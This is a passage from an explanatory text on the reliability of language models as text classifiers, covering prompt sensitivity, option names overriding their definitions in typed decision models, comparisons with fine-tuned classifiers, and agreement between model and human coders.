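Reiss (2023), in *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, checked whether ChatGPT gave the same text the same label each time. The task was to decide whether the text of a German-language website was news. Reiss wrote ten versions of the instructions, combined them with 234 texts and two temperature settings (0.25 and 1), and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 46,800 requests to GPT-3.5.

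Reiss measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers who use human coders usually want at least 0.8. Two of the instructions were identical except that one said "classify" and "classification" where the other said "rate" and "rating". Alpha between them never exceeded 0.6. If half the texts were news, an alpha of 0.6 would mean the two versions agreed on about 80% of the texts. Across all 45 pairs of instructions, alpha averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70.

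Labels varied less when Reiss repeated an identical request. At the low temperature, alpha between runs was above 0.9. At the high temperature, it reached 0.85 only when Reiss took the majority label from five runs and compared it with the majority from another five. Taking a majority removes random variation between runs, but not differences caused by the wording. The labels from the "classify" and "rate" prompts still differed too often after Reiss pooled ten runs of each.

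The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it does not show which wording was better. Reiss expects that a human coder would hardly notice the change from "classify" to "rate", which is plausible, but the study did not test this. The texts also contained menus and other website clutter. A clearer codebook might help. In a few informal tries with the least consistent prompts, the more capable GPT-4 did much better, though not perfectly.

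### When none of the labels is right

ChatGPT sometimes invented labels that were not on the list. But when Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the correct answer from the options in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, models often chose one of the remaining wrong answers, even when the prompt allowed them to reject them all.

One of the tests used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about stories for primary-school children. With the correct answer removed, a reply counted as right if it rejected the remaining options:

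| Version of the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer present | 98.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Removed, "none-of-them" added as an option | 80.2% | 49.8% | 96% |
| Removed, instructions allow "none-of-them" | 80.4% | 62.2% | 97% |
| Removed, no hint | 41.3% | 60.3% | 93% |

The last row is a little unfair to the models, since the prompt asked for "the correct option(s)", which implied that there was one. But people were not misled by this wording, and the models also did much worse than people when the prompt explicitly offered "none-of-them".

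GPT-4 did far worse when it had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. It was right 69.4% of the time when the correct category was on the list. When that category was removed, GPT-4 rejected the other 76 in only 2% to 6% of cases, depending on the hint. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because one of the remaining categories will often be a reasonable second choice, and Xu and colleagues did not test people on this task. Still, a company using such a list will receive some questions that fit no category, and this result suggests that GPT-4 would have put nearly all of them into one anyway.

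OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models, but the problem is unavoidable with typed decision models, a kind of software from 2026. These models return a probability for each allowed option and no free text, so they cannot answer that none of the options fits unless the developer has included that as an option.

### Option names against definitions

The first typed decision model, Jev, came out in September 2026, and open models with the same interface soon followed. A developer names each option, for example "billing", and adds a definition of what it covers, for example questions about invoices and refunds. Any special rule belongs in the definition. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested whether the models follow it. These are the accuracies of two open models, LAYA (in its version for typed decisions)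 and VON, on 833 items from three standard classification tasks:

| What the developer supplies | LAYA | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions only, with A, B and so on as names | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Correct definitions under the wrong names | 13.6% | 85.1% |

LAYA scored 79.7% from the definitions alone, so it could use them, but it mostly ignored them when the option names were meaningful. That does no harm if the name already conveys everything in the definition. Azizi and colleagues tested the other case by generating support tickets with a rule that appeared only in the definitions, for instance that a ticket needs escalation if an Enterprise customer asks for a refund. LAYA was right 74.2% of the time when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language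 model, improved from 78.9% to 90.9% with the same change.

One line of code accounts for the difference between LAYA and VON. LAYA puts the option's name before its definition in the model's input, while VON leaves the name out. Azizi and colleagues tested the effect of the names without changing either model's weights. When they removed the names from LAYA's input, it scored 89.1% on the tickets whatever the options were called. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy under the wrong names fell from 85.1% to 22.8% on the standard tasks.

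This matters for labels with an unusual definition. A developer might define "hate speech" as abuse of women or immigrants only, as the 2019 contest did, and still get labels that follow the ordinary meaning. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities. If the probabilities differ, the names are affecting the answer. Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, but Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) note in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* that Jev can also follow an option's name over its definition.

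Azizi and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' correction on the tickets. It raised LAYA's accuracy from 74.2% to 78.1% with meaningful names but lowered it from 89.3% to 85.1% with A and B. VON's accuracy fell from 85.2% to exactly 50%, which is chance. The correction assumes that a model's answer to an empty input reflects only bias. According to Azizi and colleagues, VON's answer to an empty ticket also reflects the definitions VON needs to reach a decision, so dividing by that answer removes useful information.

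When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, reversing the correct answers, all these models assigned "yes" almost the same probability as before. VON's accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 26.3%.

### The best models in 2026

Larger and newer models are also affected. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to benchmark questions and found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy as open ones. Added context and changes to individual words hurt Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt open models, though padding around the prompt had fairly little effect on it. Paraphrases did comparatively little harm and sometimes helped the open models, a more encouraging result than Reiss's for GPT-3.5.

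*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The tasks come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as the names, the order of clauses or the picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. A model counted as reliable on a group only if it got all four tasks right on four tries each, and the same five models averaged 85.8% by this standard.

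On average over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong on every try, and half from tasks that it got right on only some tries. Even small failure rates add up over four tasks. The five best models got the same task right on all four tries in 95.5% of cases on average. At that rate, a model would get four unrelated tasks right on every try about 83% of the time, close to the 85.8% that Kelly and colleagues measured.

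The models' failures on tasks within a group were only weakly related. A model that could not count at all would fail all four counting tasks, but the better models usually failed just one. The details of the task evidently matter, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models are sensitive to meaningless changes. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that it was harder than the others.

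The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original tasks. Pictures caused most of the failures, and the nine best models were fully reliable on 83% to 97% of text-only groups. The exam does not directly test sorting texts into categories, so it is indirect evidence about labels.

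Some of the errors resemble the trouble with the wording "Is it false that". In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail.

Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. When Kelly and colleagues switched Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, the share of maths and symbol-handling groups on which it was fully reliable fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points over the whole exam at low effort. People who label millions of posts have good reason to choose the cheaper setting, but whether they lose much reliability depends on the model.

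## Replacing trained classifiers in 24 published papers

In the 2023 evaluations, ChatGPT's strongest rivals had usually been trained on data from the same dataset as the test questions. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan tested how much this advantage still matters. They took 24 recent papers, most of which used a custom-trained model to sort, score or rank texts, and replaced that model with a typed decision model. They kept each paper's test data, label definitions and scoring as far as they could. Given only a prompt, the replacement did as well as the original on 12 of 46 test sets.

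### What a typed decision model takes in and returns

A request to a typed decision model contains a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions about it. Azizi and colleagues describe three types of question. A choice question offers named options with definitions, a score question offers the levels of a scale, and the third type asks whether a statement is true. For a customer's message about an invoice, the reply to a choice question might be 0.93 for "billing", 0.05 for "technical" and 0.02 for "account", plus a confidence score. Unlike ChatGPT in 2023, the model cannot misspell or invent a label.

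Šuppa and Kopčan mainly used Jev, which TypeSafe sells for about four cents per million input tokens, with free output. About four weeks after Jev launched, Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) counted at least twenty competitors, including models from Cloudflare and OpenAI.

The interface is new, but researchers were reading label probabilities from GPT-3 in 2020. Cloudflare's Clef is an ordinary open language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with extra training. When Šuppa and Kopčan gave both models the same questions and read Qwen's probabilities for the options, Qwen scored a median of only 1.7 points below Clef. Their results are therefore informative about language models in general.

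### A prompt alone

Šuppa and Kopčan chose the 24 papers from 18,201 published at four language-technology conferences since January 2024. They fixed the list before seeing any output and deliberately included 15 papers that looked hard, so 12 out of 46 is not an estimate of how often a prompt is good enough in general. For each task, they took the instructions from the paper's own prompt or annotation guidelines and copied its label definitions word for word. They gave Jev only the label names if the original model was given nothing more about the labels.

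They counted Jev as a replacement if it scored higher than the paper's model or at most 0.5 points lower. Seven of the results, each on the paper's own measure, show the range:

| Task | Jev, prompt only | Paper's model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this summary faithful to the story? | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| Subject of a scientific paper (53 options) | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Role of each sentence in a biomedical abstract | 90.8 | 90.8 |
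| Is this life advice safe? | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| Is the tweet for, against or neutral on a topic? | 60.7 | 81.2 |
| Type of implicit hate in a post (6 options) | 41.9 | 60.0 |
| Codes for a medical-device report (1,154 options) | 32.9 | 54.0 |

Whether Jev could replace a paper's model depended most on whether that model had trained on the paper's own labels. Jev replaced all 8 models that had not, and only 4 of the 38 that had. Even those four replacements are not very impressive, because two of the models had learned from just a few labelled examples. The other two had trained on the full training data, and Jev tied one and beat the other by 0.6 points.

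The half-point rule ignores the uncertainty in the published scores. In their survey *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022, since updated to May 2026), Scherp, Diera and colleagues found published accuracies from 60.5% to 73.5% for the same BERT model on the same medical texts. They suspect that poorly chosen training settings explain the lowest figures, so some models may have been easier to replace than others. Most of Jev's losses are too large for this to matter much, though. It scored significantly below the published score on 30 of the 46 test sets and significantly above it on 8.

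Šuppa and Kopčan tested three competing models on 45 test sets. Each model's result fell into the same broad outcome group as Jev's on at least 37 of them, so the pattern is not specific to one product.

Bucher and Martini found a similar pattern two years earlier in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024). They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus with small trained classifiers on four tasks: the tone of New York Times articles about the economy, support for a Supreme Court nominee in tweets, emotions in German political texts, and nationalist parties' positions on European integration. The trained classifiers did better on all four, and by more on the more specialised tasks. Bucher and Martini argue that a prompted model does well only if its training contained enough examples of the task, which they think is not the case for most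 classification tasks. Jev's results fit this explanation, since it did well on common judgments, such as whether a statement is true, and badly on labels that have a special meaning in one dataset.

### What "Incitement to Violence" means

Šuppa and Kopčan gave each of the 34 shortfalls one main cause:

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
| An annotation convention that the label's name does not state | 18 |
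| A very large set of labels, or labels with opaque names | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the paper's method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

Their main example of an annotation convention comes from the posts with implicit hate. One of the six labels is "Incitement to Violence", but the annotators also used it for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the name literally. It gave this label to 85 of the 900 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. Even if all 85 were correct, Jev would have missed 65 posts, and its F1 score for the label could be at most

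$$\frac{2 \times 85}{85 + 150} \approx 0.72$$

A careful human reader who saw only the label's name would probably make the same mistake. More thinking would not help much, because nothing in the post reveals the annotators' habit. This may be why writing out the reasoning helps less with classification than with calculation. Scherp and colleagues cite work in which it added only 1 to 3 percentage points on large models, and more elaborate reasoning often did no better.

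The count of 18 depends on judgment. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the two researchers checked it and changed 7 of the 34. Only 5 of the 18 cases were marked high-confidence in the draft. The rule for choosing this cause was also broad. For instance, it applied whenever the labels' meaning depended on the dataset's guidelines, even without evidence that this had caused the errors.

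Jev tends to follow an option's name over its definition, which may have added to the errors. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found that names also influence decisions among more than two options and in more than one model family, so writing the convention into the definition may not be enough.

### Writing the conventions into the prompt

If Jev fails because the questions don't state the conventions, adding them should help. Šuppa and Kopčan had run an automated search for better questions, and 20 of the resulting sets of questions contained a total of 65 sentences stating a convention. They added these sentences to the original questions. After label-bias correction (rescaling the probabilities to cancel a general preference for some labels), the score was 2.5 points higher with the sentences than without them.

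Stating the conventions raised the score on average for all 11 tasks in the test, and by more than 9 points with two of the three sets of questions for the tweets about a topic. But the complete optimized questions added 14.4 points, so the stated conventions account for only about a sixth of the gain from the search. When Šuppa and Kopčan deleted the sentences stating them from the optimized questions, the score fell by 1.3 points. That drop is not statistically significant, nor is it clearly different from the effect of deleting other text of the same length.

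The results are weak even for the main example. On the implicit hate posts, the convention sentences lowered the score by 0.8 points with one set of questions and raised it by 2.5 with another. Label-bias correction alone raised the score from 41.9 to 50.3, presumably in part because it made Jev use "Incitement to Violence" more often.

In another of the 18 cases, the task was to decide which of two events in a news story came first, with "vague" as one of the options. The original question already included the annotators' rule, which was to choose "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a more specific answer. Jev still scored 54.4, compared with 68.6 for the paper's model. One of the optimized versions, which simply defined "vague" as "not given", scored 62.4 after fitting to labelled examples.

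"Unstated rules" is therefore too strong an explanation. Trained models clearly learn something about each dataset that Jev lacks, but most of it does not seem to be a rule that someone could add to the prompt in a sentence. It could be where annotators draw the line between two similar labels, which examples show better than definitions do. It could also be a pattern in the dataset unrelated to the annotators' decisions, such as which topics tend to go with which label. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, because a classifier trained on labelled examples learns both.

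### Hundreds of labels

Jev also did worse when it had many labels to choose from. It reached a median of 87% of the paper's score with at most ten labels, but 61% with a hundred or more. It replaced none of the five models that chose among more than 300 labels.

In one cybersecurity task, a model has to match a description of an attack to one of 737 known techniques. On one test set, Jev ranked the right technique first 44% of the time, while the trained model did so 77% of the time. Jev had the name and a description of every technique, but the trained model had also seen labelled examples.

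The medical task uses reports collected by American regulators about problems with devices such as insulin pumps. Each report can need several of 1,154 codes. The codes form a hierarchy, so that "diabetic ketoacidosis" comes under "hyperglycemia", which comes under "endocrine and nutrition". A Jev choice question can have at most 255 options, so Šuppa and Kopčan asked yes/no questions from the top of the hierarchy down. This keeps the number of questions manageable, but a wrong "no" near the top can rule out the correct code further down. Jev's macro-F1 was 32.9, lower than the 43.0 that an ordinary prompted language model scored in the original paper. The trained model scored only 54.0, so medical coding is hard even with training.

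One remedy is to retrieve similar texts that people have already labelled and put them in the prompt. Scherp and colleagues list an F1 score of 81.1 for an open model with 7 billion weights that used 16 such examples to sort texts into a hierarchy of research fields, compared with 86.2 for a fine-tuned BERT. That model is small and old by the standards of 2026, so a current one might well do better.

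Small trained models also struggle with very long lists of labels. On EconBiz, a collection of economics publications with thousands of possible subject labels, BERT scored 42.1 and a simple network that ignores word order scored 45.4. Scherp and colleagues suggest that a network trained from scratch may adapt more easily to data in which a few labels are common and most are rare.

Coarse probabilities caused only one shortfall, which had little to do with language. The task was to recognise what a user wants from a virtual assistant, and the paper's method keeps every option that the model has not confidently ruled out. The score is the share of requests for which exactly one option remains. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, so when it was confidently wrong, the correct answer often got exactly 0. This happened for 1.8% of the requests used to set the threshold, more than the 1%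 the method allows, so the method kept all the options every time and the score was 0. Jev's first choice was still right 92.6% of the time. Microsoft's competing model, which doesn't round this way, scored 84.9%.

### What 500 labelled examples add

Šuppa and Kopčan next gave Jev labelled examples, which the papers' models had and Jev had lacked. They used 500 for each of 13 tasks, plus several hundred more to choose between versions. They picked eight of the tasks because conventions seemed to cause large losses on them, and added the other five by a fixed rule.

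They measured progress as the share of the original gap that a method closes:

$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{prompt-only score}}{\text{paper's score} - \text{prompt-only score}}$$

For the question about safe advice, Jev rose from 78.4 to an average of 93.1 with optimized questions, and the paper's model had 96.5. This closes 14.7 of 18.1 points, or 81% of the gap. These are the medians over the 13 tasks:

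| Method | Median gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the paper's model | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev with label-bias correction | 23% | 0 | $0.04 |
| Jev with optimized questions | 72% | 3 | $1.66 |
| Small trained classifier | 59% | 3 | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 6 | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

The small classifier was nearly always RoBERTa or the related model DeBERTa. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices in its layers. This makes it practical to fine-tune a model with 27 billion weights on 500 examples.

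The medians hide large differences between tasks, as these scores from single runs (averages of three for the small classifier) show:

| Task | Prompt only | Optimized questions | Small classifier | LoRA | Paper's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | 41.9 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Safe advice | 78.4 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Tweets on a topic | 60.7 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
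| Does one sentence follow from another, openly or by implication? | 76.8 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Order of events | 54.3 | 62.4 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 |

The small classifier did much worse on the order of events than Jev did with no labels. Its scores also varied greatly from one training run to the next, which shows that 500 examples can be too few for a small model. On easier tasks, 500 can be more than enough. Scherp and colleagues cite a study in which 100 examples per category were sometimes enough for fine-tuned models to outperform prompted ones.

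The win over the paper's model on implicit hate is less certain than it looks, because Šuppa and Kopčan had to rebuild that test set. Its exact contents were not public, so the two scores may come from different posts. They also developed their search on the eight tasks with large losses and had seen the test scores. But on the five tasks they added afterwards, the optimized questions again closed a median of 72% of the gap.

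### How the search for better questions works

An ordinary prompt optimizer tries different prompts and keeps those that most often produce the correct label. Šuppa and Kopčan's search instead looks for questions whose answers make the correct label easy to predict, even if Jev's own choice is wrong. Suppose Jev keeps answering "threat" with a probability of about 0.3 for posts that the annotators called "Incitement to Violence". Jev has mislabelled them all, but a simple formula can learn to give them the right label. The search works as follows:

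1. It starts with the original question and several others that a language model wrote from the task's definition.
2. Jev answers each question for 400 of the labelled examples. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the film-review classifier in the textbook, learns to predict the gold label from Jev's probabilities. The search scores the question by how well this works on examples held back from the fitting.
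3. A language model sees the four best questions, a summary of results for each label and eight of the worst mistakes. It proposes 20 new questions, which may use a different type of question or show Jev eight labelled examples similar to the text. Jev answers these too, and the whole step runs four times.
4. The search combines questions, since two that fail on different texts may work well together, and tries the best combinations on separate validation examples. It accepts a new version only if the score there rises by at least one point.
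5. The final version runs once on the test set.

The search typically took 11 minutes. On the eight tasks with large losses, it closed 72% of the gap, compared with 35% to 40% for GEPA, an existing optimizer that scores the label the model picks. A version of GEPA that also used labelled examples and fitted a correction before scoring closed 66%, which was not statistically significantly different from the new search. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from showing Jev examples and fitting a correction to its answers, and less from finding the best wording.

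The questions written for Jev also raised the scores of four competing decision models and the original Qwen, by an average of 15 to 22 points, when the formula was refitted to each model's answers.

### When nobody has labels

If trained classifiers owe their lead to labelled examples, that lead should disappear when they have none from the task. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 models on 22 English datasets without giving them any such examples. The tasks cover sentiment, topics, emotions and the intent behind a message, with 2 to 77 labels.

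Some small models, including versions of BERT, can classify text without task labels because they have learned from general examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To classify a review, such a model judges whether "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" follows from the text. The best of these models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.60. The best chat model, the larger Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion weights, reached 0.67, also without task labels.

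Qwen3-Reranker-8B had the highest score, 0.72. Search engines use rerankers to sort documents by how well they match a query. Aarab used the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model of about the same size from the same family, scored 0.66. Training a model to compare texts therefore seems to help with classification, even when the training doesn't involve the labels used.

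The reranker's lead over Mistral-Nemo was largest for intent (0.70 against 0.46), while Mistral-Nemo was slightly better on topics. Part of the intent gap may be due to the test format, because the chat models had to pick from a numbered or lettered list, and two of the three intent datasets have 59 and 77 labels. Aarab tested no model with more than 12 billion weights, so the benchmark does not show how the best models of 2026 would do. Some of the datasets may also have been in the models' training text.

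### Reading left to right or in both directions

Scherp and colleagues give two reasons why large language models trail small trained classifiers. The large models have not been trained on the task, and models such as GPT process text from left to right, which "seems to be suboptimal" for classification.

GPT and BERT differ in attention, the part of the network that lets each token use information from other tokens. In GPT, a token can use only the tokens before it, which suits a program that writes because the next word doesn't exist yet. BERT lets each token use those on both sides. In "The bank was steep and muddy", BERT can therefore use "steep" to interpret "bank" while processing that word. GPT processes "bank" without access to "steep" and can combine the two only at later tokens. By the last token it has access to the whole sentence, so reading from left to right doesn't hide any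 of the text, though it might make the information harder to use.

One way to test this is to remove the restriction. Scherp and colleagues report results for a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights that could read in both directions. It scored 84.1, 77.2 and 84.5 on three datasets, while BERT, a far smaller model, scored 86.2, 79.1 and 86.4. Two-way reading was evidently not enough for Llama to catch up, but the comparison doesn't include the same Llama with the restriction left in, so we can't tell whether removing it helped.

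Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, left the restriction in place and changed the output. They trained a small classifier on the network's internal state at the last token, which can draw on the whole text, and trained LoRA matrices in the rest of the model. On patents sorted into five categories, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 0.860, against 0.854 for a BERT model specialised in patents. On a second collection, where a patent could have several labels, the Llama model scored 0.785, against 0.806 for the best BERT model. These figures exclude a few training runs that failed completely, but the successful runs scored close to BERT without reading in both directions.

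Qwen3.8-27B also reads from left to right, yet after LoRA training on the same 500 examples it was significantly better than the best small classifier on 9 of 13 tasks and significantly worse on none. The large models' weaker results with a prompt alone therefore have much more to do with the lack of labelled examples than with the direction of reading. This comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from reading in both directions at equal size, because Qwen3.8-27B has more than 60 times as many weights as the classifiers it beat. Testing that would require training two models of the same size on the same text, one limited to reading left to right and one not, and then fine-tuning both on the same labels.

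## Models and human coders given the same instructions

Šuppa and Kopčan scored Jev against gold labels from people who often knew more about the task than its written instructions contained. A mismatch with such a label may come from the model's error, gaps in the instructions, or a text that careful people read differently. Giving people and models the same codebook (the written instructions for assigning labels) and comparing their answers is one way to find out which.

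In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same instructions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The model and the workers labelled tweets and news articles about politics and content moderation, for example by topic or by stance on a law. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, at a thirtieth of the cost.

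Gilardi and colleagues trained political science students to produce the reference labels. Two students labelled each text, and the researchers counted only the texts on which both agreed. The students agreed 79% of the time, so this excluded roughly a fifth of the texts, probably the most ambiguous ones. On the clearer texts that remained, ChatGPT came closer than the crowd workers to the students' labels, but because those labels were the reference, the comparison cannot show that ChatGPT was better than the students.

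Two runs of ChatGPT also agreed with each other more often than two human coders did. They gave the same label 91% of the time at the default temperature and 97% at a low one, while two crowd workers agreed on 56% of labels. But two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than two people answering separately, and rewording the instructions can still change many labels.

ChatGPT was only 59% accurate at deciding whether tweets from 2023 were about content moderation. It had trouble with tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attributed to a lack of examples in the prompt. If they are right, a weakness in the instructions lowered the model's score.

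### Fourteen studies, 13 models and three people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did not treat any set of labels as correct. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts at random from each study's data. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), and three PhD students trained in political science used the same codebooks to decide whether each text fitted the concept. The students did not discuss hard cases. Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts from one study.

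To measure agreement, they used Krippendorff's alpha, as Reiss did for repeated runs of ChatGPT. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two coders label 100 texts "yes" or "no" and disagree on 10 of them. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 are different. If 100 of the labels are "yes", this is 0.503, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.503 ≈ 0.80. If only 20 are "yes", it is

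$$\frac{2 \times 20 \times 180}{200 \times 199} \approx 0.181$$

and alpha falls to 1 − 0.10/0.181 ≈ 0.45. The coders agree on 90% of the texts in both cases, but when "yes" is rare, much of that agreement could come from both of them usually answering "no".

Agreement among the three students varied enormously, as six of the 14 studies show:

| Concept | Average agreement between two students | Alpha |
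|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

The models agreed less with the students in studies where the students agreed less with each other. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students averaged 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44.

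Human disagreement also limits how well any model can score. An average agreement of 53.3% on emotive rhetoric means that the students were unanimous on 30 texts and split two to one on the other 70. On a split text, a model can match at most two of the three. Its average agreement with them therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{30 \times 1 + 70 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{100} \approx 77\%$$

A model could score higher against a single student, but only by reproducing that student's own choices on texts that the others read differently.

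### The texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues next tested whether people and models disagree about the same texts. They set one student aside and split the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the seven studies with higher agreement, the models matched that student on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

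This is good evidence that some texts are hard for everybody. If the students had disagreed only through random slips, a disagreement between two of them would be unrelated to the text, and the models would match the third student equally often in both groups. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts where the students disagreed as on texts where the students agreed.

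Five political scientists with expertise in the subject labelled 20 texts from one of two studies. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, but 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided, so even experts often disagreed about the difficult cases.

Some of the difficulty came from the codebooks. One question was whether a speech at the United Nations presented climate change as a security threat. The codebook listed threats to a country's survival as a borderline case but did not explain how to label them. Even a skilled reader could not tell from it how to label ambiguous texts such as the Maldives' speech about the threat to "the very existence of our tiny country".

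To test whether a better codebook would help, one of the researchers rewrote the codebook for an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer rules and examples. Alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the students and several of the models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse than before, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

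The students had already labelled these texts once, so familiarity may account for some of their improvement. The online workers are a cleaner test because Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned them to one codebook or the other. Their alpha was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one, though only 22 people took part.

Average agreement with the students was lower for the online workers (an alpha of 0.20) than for the models (0.33). Both figures are low because the researchers chose half of the workers' texts from those that most divided the models. The result supports Gilardi and colleagues' finding about crowd workers, and it does not rely on gold labels.

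### Are models and people equivalent?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models are "observationally equivalent" as coders. This is a strong claim for the evidence, because they did not define how close the two had to be to count as equivalent, and in the studies with higher agreement, an alpha of 0.47 is well below the students' 0.61.

The three students also wrote the paper and expected a particular result. They compared their labels with the original researchers' labels in three studies and disagreed with them no more than with each other, so biased coding is less of a worry. A bigger problem is that they had no practice round and did not discuss difficult texts. Practice and discussion normally raise agreement between people, and a low human standard is easier for a model to meet.

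*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives an example of how much training can matter. In a study of how politicians claim credit for decisions at European summits, coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and changes to the codebook. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The models in the 14 studies matched people who were in roughly the same position as these independent coders. The comparison does not show whether the models would match a trained team.

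All 14 tasks were yes/no questions, with codebooks that GPT-5.5 had drafted from the published articles and the authors had corrected. To see whether this mattered, Nakamura and colleagues added three studies with detailed codebooks by other researchers. In one, which sorted sentences from party manifestos into economic policy, social policy or neither, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had reached 0.45 among themselves. In another, which sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, the two models reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, compared with 0.46 for the three authors. The result for the best models therefore isn't limited to yes/no questions, although weaker models often fell short.

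A model can agree with human coders and be wrong, since both can make the same mistake. The definitions in the 14 main studies were about ten words long and close to the ordinary meaning of each concept. A coder who ignored the codebook and relied on the name "negative campaigning" would probably have given mostly the same answers. When the researchers removed parts of the prompt for seven open models, they found that the classification rules added about three percentage points to agreement with the students, and the definition added less than one. High agreement on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a definition that differs from ordinary usage.

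### When a riot is not a "riot"

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) warn that models may rely on a label's everyday meaning even when they have the full codebook. Political scientists often define familiar words in unusual ways. For example, two projects that count protests differ on whether to include rallies in support of a policy.

The codebook for violence in Pakistan classifies a mob beating up police officers who have raided a gambling den as a "violent political demonstration". Most people would call this a riot, but under the codebook state forces normally cannot be one of the sides in a riot. A careful coder might object that the codebook also defines such demonstrations as responses to a political event, and a gambling raid is hardly political.

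Halterman and Keith tested four small open models from 2024, with 7 to 12 billion weights, on this codebook and two others, one of which has 142 categories. The models had trouble following the codebooks from a prompt alone, and fine-tuning on labelled examples improved performance by up to 55%. The results of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the Pakistani reports suggest that stronger models cope much better, though those two models may have seen the data in training, since Halterman and Keith had published it.

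Tai and Li tested how category names influence a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, by replacing the 12 names with codes such as L001 and leaving the definitions unchanged. The F1 score for riots rose from 0.67 to 0.80. With the name visible, the model had missed nearly half of the riots, perhaps because the codebook's category includes clashes between groups that people wouldn't ordinarily call riots. But hiding the names lowered the score for "other" from 0.40 to 0.24 and the average over all categories from 0.72 to 0.69.

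### What an incomplete codebook does to the results

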